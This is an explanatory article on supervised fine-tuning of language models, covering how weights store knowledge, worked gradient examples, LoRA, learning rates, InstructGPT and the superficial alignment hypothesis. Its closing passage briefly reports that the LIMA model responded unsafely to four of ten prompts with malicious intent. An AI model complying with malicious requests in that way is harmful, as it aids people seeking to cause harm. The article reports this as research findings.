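# Supervised fine-tuning as a way to improve what a deployed language model knows

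## How language models are trained and what stays fixed in use

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing language model on example inputs paired with the outputs the model should give. Developers use it before release to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and some also use it after release to add facts or skills. SFT changes the numbers inside the model, so its effects last from one conversation to the next, unlike the effects of what a user types into a chat. Whether SFT is a good way to teach a model something new depends a lot on how the model acquired its existing knowledge.

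### Tokens, weights and training

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. These pieces, called tokens, can be short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. How much text a token covers depends on how the developer splits text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for one of the company's models, puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words under the company's current scheme and about 750,000 under the older one.

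To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. Making a passage more probable means raising these factors.

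A language model's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates their training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early on, the network's guesses at the next word are close to random. The training program compares each guess with real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a measure of error (the loss function), and repeats this over millions of sentences.

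Facts get into the weights as a by-product of learning to predict text. A network can't reliably continue "The capital of Mongolia is" unless its weights somehow encode the answer. But the weights contain no table of capitals that an engineer could open and correct. Saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it can produce the fact when it isn't in the model's input.

Developers usually train language models in a fixed order, which *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) summarises as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL) and then deployment. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Even small models are trained on trillions of tokens. Google used about 2 trillion for the version of Gemma 3 with one billion weights, and Meta used about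 15 trillion for the version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion. A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but not much use as an assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. SFT on sample conversations trains it to respond as an assistant. In RL, the model then produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

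During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. It tests the most promising ones for ability and safety, then releases one. In practice, training stages can overlap or repeat.

### After release

A released model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If a user points out a mistake, the correction joins the context, the text the model can read while producing its current answer, and the model will usually take account of it for as long as it stays there. A new conversation starts from the same weights without the correction, so the mistake comes back. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the same problem in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that works out a difficult request today starts from zero when the request returns tomorrow.

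Fixed weights also go out of date. A model's knowledge cutoff can mean either the date its training text ends or the date after which that text is too thin for the model's knowledge to be reliable. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had training data up to July 2025, but the company's comparison of its models gives February 2025 as the limit of that model's reliable knowledge. The dates probably differ because people keep writing about an event for months afterwards, so the last months of training data cover recent events thinly. For Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, both dates are June 2026. Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5 at that point, so a customer could be using a model whose reliable knowledge was a year and a half old.

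The weights can still change later. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes providers updating them centrally every few weeks to months, not after each exchange with a user. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. A user's correction may therefore be used to train a later version, but it would be among a great many other conversations and may make no difference.

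Tablan and colleagues give three drawbacks of updating a model's weights immediately. Training requires infrastructure, it risks catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier knowledge or skills through training on new material), and every change requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks, because the earlier tests were run on the old weights.

### Where new knowledge can go

In an invented example, a firm's programmers use a coding assistant whose training text ends in January. In April somebody releases Gustline, a library (a package of ready-made code) for reading data from weather stations. Its main function is `open_feed`, which requires a time zone. In May a programmer asks the assistant for code that uses Gustline. The weights contain nothing about Gustline, and the assistant produces a call to `load_station`, which looks right but doesn't exist. This is a hallucination, a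 fluent but false or unsupported statement by a model. The programmer corrects it. A week later a colleague asks for the same thing and gets `load_station` again.

The firm could put the missing knowledge in the context, documents the assistant can search, written notes, a tool, or the weights. Supervised fine-tuning changes only the weights.

The easiest way to give a deployed model new information is through its context. A programmer can paste a manual into the conversation, and most manuals will fit in a context of a million tokens, such as that of Claude Fable 5.1. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps with real libraries. The researchers collected functions and other callable parts of Python libraries (application programming interfaces, or APIs) that had appeared or changed after December 2023, wrote programming tasks around them, and ran the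 code that models produced. On 348 of these tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with seven billion weights, succeeded 0.3% of the time without documentation and 71.3% of the time with it, with no change to its weights. The 0.3% figure is partly a result of task selection, since the researchers kept only tasks that the model had failed three times unaided.

Text in the context doesn't always override what a model learned in training, though. Suppose Gustline were a new version of an old library, and the model had learned from a lot of code written for the old version. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of conflict in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, using 270 real changes to popular Python libraries. Given only a short description of a change, the models at least partly adopted it in about 75% of cases, and 42.55% of the code that did so ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to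 66.36%. In some failures, the model repeated the old call even though the new instructions were in its context. The eleven models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which were old by 2026, so current assistants probably do better.

Programmers also have to paste the manual in every time. Retrieval automates this step. When a request comes in, software searches a collection of documents and places the best matches in the context. The firm adds Gustline's manual to the collection once, and every programmer benefits. But the search may return the wrong page, or the right one mixed in with others. When Liu and colleagues replaced hand-picked documentation with the top five search results, success on their full set of 1,670 tasks fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Part of the drop remained even on tasks where the search had found the right API.

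Notes can preserve what comes up during the work. After the correction in May, the assistant could write "when reading a station with Gustline, call `open_feed` and give the time zone" to a file that it consults in later sessions. Tablan and colleagues tried something similar with customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, where each agent made four attempts at each of 97 tasks and wrote a rule to a shared store after every attempt. For the model Mistral Large, notes based on the correct solution to each failed task raised the success rate to 2.6 times that of the same agent without notes. I would not read too much into the size of that gain, because the later attempts were at the same tasks and the agent had already received the answers. The researchers' company also makes the memory system. More surprisingly, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each did better with the other's notes than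 with none, whereas a change to one model's weights is generally useless to a model of a different design.

If the assistant can run commands on the programmer's machine, nobody needs to write down which arguments `open_feed` takes. The assistant can look them up in Python, and the result will match the installed version, which a manual may not.

The model can use retrieved pages, notes and tool output only once they are in its context. This text is kept in different places until then, but the model processes it with the same weights that produced `load_station`.

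The firm could instead change the weights by training the assistant on Gustline's manual, or on programming requests paired with correct Gustline code. If this worked, the knowledge would be available in every conversation without a search or any use of context space, but it may not work. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports an attempt with a real library, cyclopts, whose release postdates the models' original training data. The training text listed the library's 67 public functions and other components with their parameters. The models memorised the listings, yet one with four billion weights correctly answered only 2.7% of questions about which parameter came in which position. Evidently, a model can learn to continue a text without being able to answer questions about it.

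Liu and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-Coder on tasks involving some APIs, then tested it on others. The training made the model better at using documentation for the unfamiliar APIs, raising its success rate from 71.3% to 82.8%. Without documentation, it still succeeded only 2.3% of the time. The test APIs were deliberately left out of training, so the experiment doesn't show what training on their documentation would have achieved.

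### Continual learning

Continual learning means lasting updates to a model or agent while it is in use, ideally without forgetting. The assistant's note about time zones fits this definition, but a manual pasted into a single conversation hardly does, because its effect ends with the conversation.

Not everyone uses "continual learning" this way. In older research, according to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), the problem was how a network could learn a new task without forgetting an earlier one. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) adds the aim that what a system learns on one task should help it with others. Some people use a stricter definition. In a discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader describes an agent that records the user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up later, and the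 reply is that this is definitely not "real" continual learning.

The strict usage marks a real difference, since the database grows while the network's own abilities don't change. But the firm with the weather stations cares whether the assistant gets `open_feed` right next week, and a note may be enough for that. The wider definition is useful because it lets us compare a note and a weight change as two solutions to the same problem.

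It also makes continual learning a matter of degree. A provider that retrains its model every few months does a little of it. An assistant that revises its notes after every job learns more often, though its updates may be shallow. Systems also differ in how long an update lasts, how much else it damages, and how well the lesson carries over to new cases. Carrying a lesson over is harder than it sounds. *Continual Learning Bench* gives systems series of tasks with a shared hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase, and measures how much they improve with experience. Agents often generalized too far from what they had just seen. The Gustline equivalent would be an assistant whose first job involved a station on London time, and which then assumed that every station was on London time.

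### Why SFT, continued pretraining and distillation belong together

A developer can train the assistant on Gustline in several ways. In continued pretraining, the developer continues next-token prediction on plain documents, here the manual and perhaps some forum posts about the library. In SFT, the training text consists of requests and good answers. In distillation, a model writes the answers. This model is often stronger than the assistant, but in self-distillation it is the same model with extra help. For example, the developer might give the assistant the manual, collect its answers, and then train it to give those answers without the manual.

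These methods differ in where the text comes from and how it is laid out, but they change the network in much the same way. Each supplies a target, either a text or a teacher model's probabilities for each next token, and adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions fit the target better. All of them can be called "supervised updates". *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* groups methods similarly. It places SFT and a form of self-distillation under supervised learning, and treats reinforcement learning as a separate family.

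In reinforcement learning, the assistant would write Gustline code, a program would run it, and training would strengthen whatever passed. No one has to write a model answer, but the assistant must occasionally produce `open_feed` on its own, or there is nothing to strengthen. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that online reinforcement learning adapted to changed facts better than the other methods it compared, despite what looks like a serious handicap with unfamiliar facts. Noisy scores could disrupt it, however.

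Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to first guess the correct function call, because the training text already contains it. But training also reinforces incidental patterns in that text, so if all of a firm's sample code happens to use London time, the model becomes more likely to use it too.

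## What one supervised update does to the weights

Supervised training changes the weights in hundreds or thousands of small steps. A single step is simple enough to work out by hand, and doing so shows why teaching a model one answer can change its answers to questions outside the training data.

### From an example to a loss

An SFT example consists of a prompt, x, and an answer, y, whose tokens are y_1 to y_T. The training program joins the two and runs the network over the whole sequence. At each position, the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

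The program looks up the probability that the network gave to each token of the answer, and adds up the negative logarithms:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

y_<t stands for the answer tokens before y_t, and log is the natural logarithm. L is the cross-entropy loss. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to L, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61.

The network processes the prompt, but the prompt's tokens don't count towards the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data for assistants, multiplies the loss by 1 for tokens in the assistant's answers and by 0 for all others. Without this multiplier, the model would also be trained to produce customers' questions. Some researchers think the prompt is worth learning from anyway. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting its tokens too, and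 *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes separate multipliers for prompt and answer, partly because giving answers full weight may make a model overfit their common phrases.

When the network predicts the fifth token of the answer, its input includes the four correct tokens that precede it, even if the network would have generated something else. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the program score a whole answer in one forward pass, but it doesn't train the model to continue from its own mistakes.

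### A worked example

Suppose an invented company, Tarn Logistics, replaced its chief executive, Marsh, with Okoro after a model's training data ended. When asked who runs the company, the model gives Marsh a probability of 0.90, Okoro 0.02 and everything else 0.08. For simplicity, each name is one token and "everything else" is a single third option. The correct answer in the training example is "Okoro", so the loss is −log 0.02, or 3.91.

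The program now needs the gradient, which tells it how fast the loss rises as each number in the network rises. For the scores, the gradient is just the probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Subtracting the gradient from the scores reduces the loss. With a step of size 1, this happens:

| Answer | Probability before | Target | Gradient | Change in score | Probability after |
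|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.74 |
| Okoro | 0.02 | 1 | −0.98 | +0.98 | 0.11 |
| Everything else | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.15 |

Okoro is now five times as probable as before, but the model would still say Marsh about three times in four. The correction has also made the model more likely to name some third person. The probability of "everything else" has nearly doubled even though its score fell, because Marsh's score fell much further and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities.

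Repeating the same step raises the probability of Okoro to 0.35 and then to 0.61. The push on Okoro's score shrinks from 0.98 to 0.89 to 0.65, because the gradient is largest for the tokens the model predicts worst and shrinks as the prediction improves. If the right token already had a probability of 0.99, the push would be only 0.01.

A real update can't change the scores directly. The program works backwards through the network to find each weight's effect on the loss (backpropagation), and then sets

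new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. Most training programs also rescale the gradient using its recent history, and average it over a batch of several examples.

### Why other answers move too

A simplified model shows how an update spreads. Suppose the network turns each prompt into a list of numbers, h, scaled to length 1, and has a list of weights, w, for each possible answer. An answer's score is w·h, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training changes only the w's.

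The gradient on Okoro's weights is then −0.98h, so a step of size 1 adds 0.98h to them. On the training prompt, this raises Okoro's score by 0.98, as in the table. On a different prompt, with list h′, it raises the score by 0.98(h·h′). The factor h·h′ is 1 if the network represents the two prompts identically and 0 if the representations have nothing in common.

The correct answer to "Who was the chief executive of Tarn Logistics in 2019?" is Marsh. If h·h′ is 0.8 and the model starts with the same probabilities as before, one step on the original question lowers the probability of Marsh on the 2019 question from 0.90 to 0.79 and raises that of Okoro from 0.02 to 0.08. After three steps, Marsh is at 0.44 and Okoro at 0.40, so the model is close to giving a false answer about 2019, though no training example mentioned that year. The same calculation applies to the question "Who is in charge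 at Tarn?", where the developer would want the update to spread this way.

In a real network, the weights that produce h change as well, and most names take more than one token. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a version for whole networks. After a small step on a training example u, the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens on another prompt o change by approximately

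Δ log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

G is the predicted probability minus the target on the training example, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. K measures how much the scores on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. In the simplified model, K is h·h′. The formula holds for one small step. Applying it to a whole training run also requires assuming that the examples' relative influence on one another stays fairly stable.

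Ren and Sutherland checked the predictions by fine-tuning small models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. The training answers became more probable throughout. Rephrased versions of them became more probable at first because they resembled the training answers, but later became less probable because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Random strings of words became less probable from the start.

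The most worrying result was that answers to some training questions kept becoming more probable as replies to other questions. The researchers suggest that this is why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from another. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tracked the probabilities of prepared answers, which can rise and still be far too low for the model ever to write those answers.

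In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) looked at what models wrote after training. They prepared 1,320 short texts, many of them odd, and trained a model on each one separately. After training on a text that said people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as a colour for sand and polluted water. The pattern appeared in both continued pretraining and SFT, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it.

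The best predictor of this spillover was the keyword's probability in its text before training. Spillover was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little above that. The gradient formula explains some of this, since an improbable token receives a stronger push. But the push is nearly the same at one in a thousand (0.999) as at one in a hundred thousand (0.99999), so the size of a single step can't fully explain the pattern. A more surprising text also needs a larger total change before the model has learned it. Sun and colleagues found that learning and spillover rose together in Google's PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say the mechanism is still unknown.

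### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning applies the update to every weight. Most weights are in large matrices, and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million. For each weight, the program normally stores a gradient and two running averages, so training takes much more memory than using the model.

A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves the original matrix W alone and trains a correction to it:

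W′ = W + BA

For the matrix above, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank. At rank 16, A and B together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original matrix. But the correction can depend on only 16 independent combinations of the 4,096 numbers coming into the matrix. The software also multiplies BA by a constant to control its size.

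Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. The first step changes only B, because nothing in A can affect the output while B is zero.

After training, the developer can add BA to W, so the model runs at its original speed, or store the adapter separately and load it when needed. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the storage for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A firm that trained an adapter on the Gustline library could also remove it if the results were bad.

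*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on four business datasets, using models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. In all 72 matched comparisons, full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA on examples kept out of training, measured by loss. But LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and ranks above 64 added almost nothing. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, found the two methods equally good on small and medium datasets if adapters covered all the network's layers. LoRA also needed only about two-thirds as much computation per pass, but it fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store.

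A software manual is unlikely to exceed the storage capacity of even a small adapter. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store about two bits per weight. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million weights, so it could store about six million bits. Ordinary text carries roughly one bit of information per token for a language model, so a manual of 100,000 tokens might need 100,000 bits, or a few times that if its contents are very unfamiliar. When a model trained on a manual can't answer questions about it, lack of capacity is probably not the reason.

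Even with W fixed, an update can still spread beyond the intended prompts, as in the Tarn example, because the adapter is applied to every prompt. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that LoRA training on even very small datasets can badly damage a model's other abilities.

### Learning rate and repeated passes

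The worked example changed three scores with a step of size 1. Fine-tuning changes millions or billions of weights that act together, so useful learning rates are tiny. O'Neill and colleagues got the best results at about 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of roughly 33. Thinking Machines found a ratio of about ten and had no adequate theory to explain it. The two groups used different data, and only O'Neill's main runs lowered the learning rate during training, so the exact ratio may not hold for other projects.

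A learning rate that is too high can ruin a run. Of the 1,008 runs that O'Neill and colleagues planned for their main comparison, 38 failed to improve on the untrained model, and all 38 used LoRA at a rate of 0.003, three times the best value. Less extreme rates can also do harm that doesn't show up in results on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that SFT runs with similar gains on a new task could differ greatly in how much else the model lost, and that lower learning rates were generally safer.

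The developer also chooses the number of epochs, or full passes through the data. With 5,000 examples in batches of eight, an epoch takes 625 steps, but each example contributes to only one of them. Since Okoro needed three steps to overtake Marsh even at a large step size, one epoch may not be enough for the model to learn a new fact.

The evidence on repeating training examples is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two epochs on their business tasks, the loss on unseen examples began to rise, answer quality stopped improving, and the models got worse at following general instructions. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit from repetition when they trained models on long step-by-step solutions (*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*). With the same number of updates, Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on mathematics and science tests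 after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200.

Loss on unseen examples rose in that experiment too, but test scores still improved. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the model finishing more of its solutions within the length limit. It finished only 24% after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. A model that had only just started to learn the format of a long solution may have needed more practice with it, whereas the business tasks involved less format to learn.

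### Where the target text comes from

The table compares the text and the signal that each kind of training uses.

| Method | Source of the training text | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Existing documents | The next token, throughout the document |
| SFT | People or models, writing answers to prompts | The next token, in the answer only |
| Distillation | A teacher model, or the model in training | The teacher's tokens, or its probabilities for all possible next tokens |
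| Reinforcement learning | The model in training | A score, often one for the whole output |

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as SFT, except that it counts every word instead of leaving out a prompt. Suppose a news report says, "On Monday, Tarn Logistics named Okoro as chief executive." The loss includes "On Monday". More importantly, the model learns to predict "Okoro" after "Tarn Logistics named". The network may represent those words quite differently from a question about who runs the company, so h·h′ in the simplified model may be small. This is one possible reason the models in *In-Cell Learning* memorised a library's listings but couldn't answer questions about them.

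Distillation can replace the targets of 1 and 0 with a teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher with access to the news gives Okoro 0.90, Marsh 0.04 and everything else 0.06. The gradient is still probability minus target, so the push on Okoro's score is 0.88 instead of 0.98, and it falls to zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In the self-distillation method that Joshi and colleagues compared with SFT, the student first writes an answer. A slowly updated copy of the same model, with the correct answer in its context, then supplies target probabilities for each token position in the student's answer. The student therefore trains on its own text (on-policy data), including its mistakes.

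Suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for Okoro and 0 for any other answer. The model will earn the reward once in fifty attempts on average, so the average push on Okoro's score is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, which is a fiftieth of the push from SFT. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in general, SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards only an exact copy of the training answer and divides the update by that answer's probability.

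Wu and colleagues consider this multiplier a flaw because it lets rare tokens dominate training and encourages overfitting. They therefore multiply each token's loss by the token's current probability. On mathematics tests, this raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights by 15.66 percentage points, compared with 2.09 for ordinary SFT. But the change looks counterproductive for new facts, because it would cut the first push on Okoro from 0.98 to about 0.02. That would remove the main advantage SFT has when the model doesn't yet know the answer. The method probably suits skills that a model already partly has.

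The signals also carry different amounts of information. Thinking Machines estimates that supervised training can provide information in proportion to the number of tokens, while the usual form of reinforcement learning provides about one bit per attempt. A score of 0 shows that Marsh is wrong but not who is right. But Wolfe points out in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that the SFT loss grows very large if the model gives a training answer a probability near zero, so the model has to give every answer in the dataset more than a negligible probability, including the bad ones.

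### Truth, reasons and wording

The loss depends only on the text and the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. If the news about Okoro were a hoax, the loss would still be 3.91 and the weights would change in the same way.

Kopiczko and colleagues tested the effect of incorrect training text by having a larger model solve mathematics problems and dividing its solutions by whether the final answer was correct. Olmo3-7B learned about as much from the incorrect solutions as from the correct ones. After 16 passes, it scored 40.0% on one mathematics competition when trained on incorrect solutions and 37.3% when trained on correct ones. On a second competition, the scores were 33.3% and 34.2%, respectively. The researchers suggest that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems and so contained more useful reasoning. Whether or not that is right, the model benefited from the reasoning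 in the solutions, and it mattered little whether their final answers were correct. Incorrect text wouldn't teach a model a fact like Okoro's appointment, because the conclusion is the only thing to learn.

The loss also doesn't depend on why an answer is right. The rules that Okoro runs Tarn now, that Okoro has always run Tarn, and that Okoro runs every logistics company all make the training answer equally probable. Which rule the model ends up closest to depends on how its earlier training led it to represent the prompts and on the rest of the data. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that models gave more false answers as they learned new facts through SFT. Adding an explanation to the training answer may help, but the loss only makes the explanation's words more probable too.

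Training penalizes the model for wording a correct answer differently from the example. If the example reads "Okoro took over in March" and the model would have written "The chief executive is Okoro", the loss is high at the first word. Training on a single phrasing can therefore teach the phrasing along with the fact. To teach the fact itself, a developer can include several phrasings, as well as a question about who was chief executive in 2019, to which the answer is still Marsh.

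## What supervised fine-tuning does before a model is released

Because SFT trains a model on the wording of an answer as well as its content, developers can use it to teach a way of answering. Before release, they use it mainly for this purpose, for example to get a pretrained model to respond to a request for a poem with a poem instead of more requests.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, made from GPT-3, set the pattern for later assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, wrote the fine-tuning examples. At first the contractors also had to invent the prompts, because few customers sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. Later prompts came largely from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT. The SFT dataset had about 13,000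 prompts, each with a contractor's answer. In a related sample of customers' prompts, 46% asked for a piece of writing and only 12% were open factual questions.

Two more steps followed. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. Its loss for a pair of answers is

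−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores and a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Nobody had to write or rank answers to these prompts.

RL therefore adds information that the contractors' examples lack, because each example shows one good answer, while RL uses rankings of the model's own answers. Contractors preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully designed prompt, and preferred the RL model to both. They chose the full-sized InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time.

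They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model almost certainly knew less, so its advantage must have come from how it used what it knew. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. OpenAI also fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks, and both did slightly worse than the model trained on 13,000 prompts. The public collections were weighted towards classification and short questions, which customers seldom wanted.

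### Present practice

Models now write many of the examples, and developers combine the training stages in more ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The largest has 1.6 trillion weights and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for different subjects, each with fine-tuning followed by RL. It combined them through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes answers and the specialists supply the target probabilities. For tasks that a program can't check, the model itself grades answers against written criteria. DeepSeek needed only a small set of human annotations to train it to do this.

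Other developers then use such models as teachers. For the K2-Horizon family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and another company's Kimi K3 produced most of the SFT tasks and worked solutions. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers didn't filter the solutions for correctness during the main phase of SFT, and they applied SFT after RL for three of the models. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a version of the open model OLMo 3 that had RL but no SFT. SFT is the usual way to make an assistant, but RL can sometimes start directly from a pretrained model.

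The examples now cover much more than conversation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a sample of 200,000 examples from the post-training data that NVIDIA publishes. Half were general chat, a quarter were multiple-choice science questions, and a quarter were software tasks in which the model had to find the files relevant to a reported bug, write the fix or write a test. For agents, an example can be a whole series of tool calls. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers first trained a trial model, used it to find the decisions where failed runs tended to go wrong, and added corrected continuations to the final model's training data.

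SFT datasets have grown too. A model with only 0.3 billion weights had an SFT dataset of about 3.16 million examples and 1.83 billion tokens, according to the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026). The dataset has over 200 times as many examples as InstructGPT's SFT dataset had prompts, but less than a thousandth as many tokens as the 2 trillion that Google used to pretrain the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3.

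### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If so little text turns a text predictor into an assistant, SFT may teach it hardly anything new. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style or format to use with people.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, without RL. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. They wrote 200 more themselves, and the last 50 came from a collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers were similar in style.

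Paid judges then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RL, in 65%. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. These ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, because judges can prefer a well-organised answer that contains a mistake. LIMA shows that 1,000 examples can teach a good style of answering, but it doesn't rule out that SFT can teach other things.

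Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the claim in a form that researchers can measure. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain training examples, adapter weights or a prompt. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes C small for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute C exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit.

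On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Although its contents were compressed using the model's own predictions, the program is still too small to contain a course in arithmetic, so the model must have had most of the ability already.

Information that takes only a few bits to specify can still be new to the model, however. In the Tarn Logistics example, the model gave Okoro a probability of 0.02, so specifying the name takes fewer than six bits, even though the appointment is new information. The GSM8K result is convincing because one short program helped with many problems whose answers it didn't contain, whereas a list of new facts would help only with questions about those facts.

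Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance often keeps improving with more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute this objection to Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), and reply that a small amount of information can be enough for a high score even if it isn't enough for the highest possible one. Their own results are compatible with the objection. The best GSM8K score they could get from the pretrained SmolLM3 was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% after its developers post-trained it. Part of that gap may exist because the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems.

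Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used a stricter test. They counted as superficial only what a model could learn by adjusting its last layer, which turns its internal representation into scores for tokens. In the simplified model of the previous section, this means training the w's and leaving h unchanged. Adjusting the last layer wasn't enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to count as superficial only the knowledge this layer can reach.

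An experiment on reasoning suggests a middle position. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player reaches a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing given numbers. The solutions included false starts and checks. Although the game requires only arithmetic, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. The mathematics must have come from pretraining, but SFT taught the model more than a format, because it learned to try an approach, check it and go back. With the same data, InternLM2.5-20B, which was weaker at mathematics before the training, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

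### Knowledge and conduct in the same weights

The answers in SFT data also show a model whether to answer, how confident to sound and what character to present. Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's data with this in mind. They excluded forum answers written in the first person, began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question, and included 13 harmful requests with answers that explained why the assistant wouldn't fully comply. LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit.

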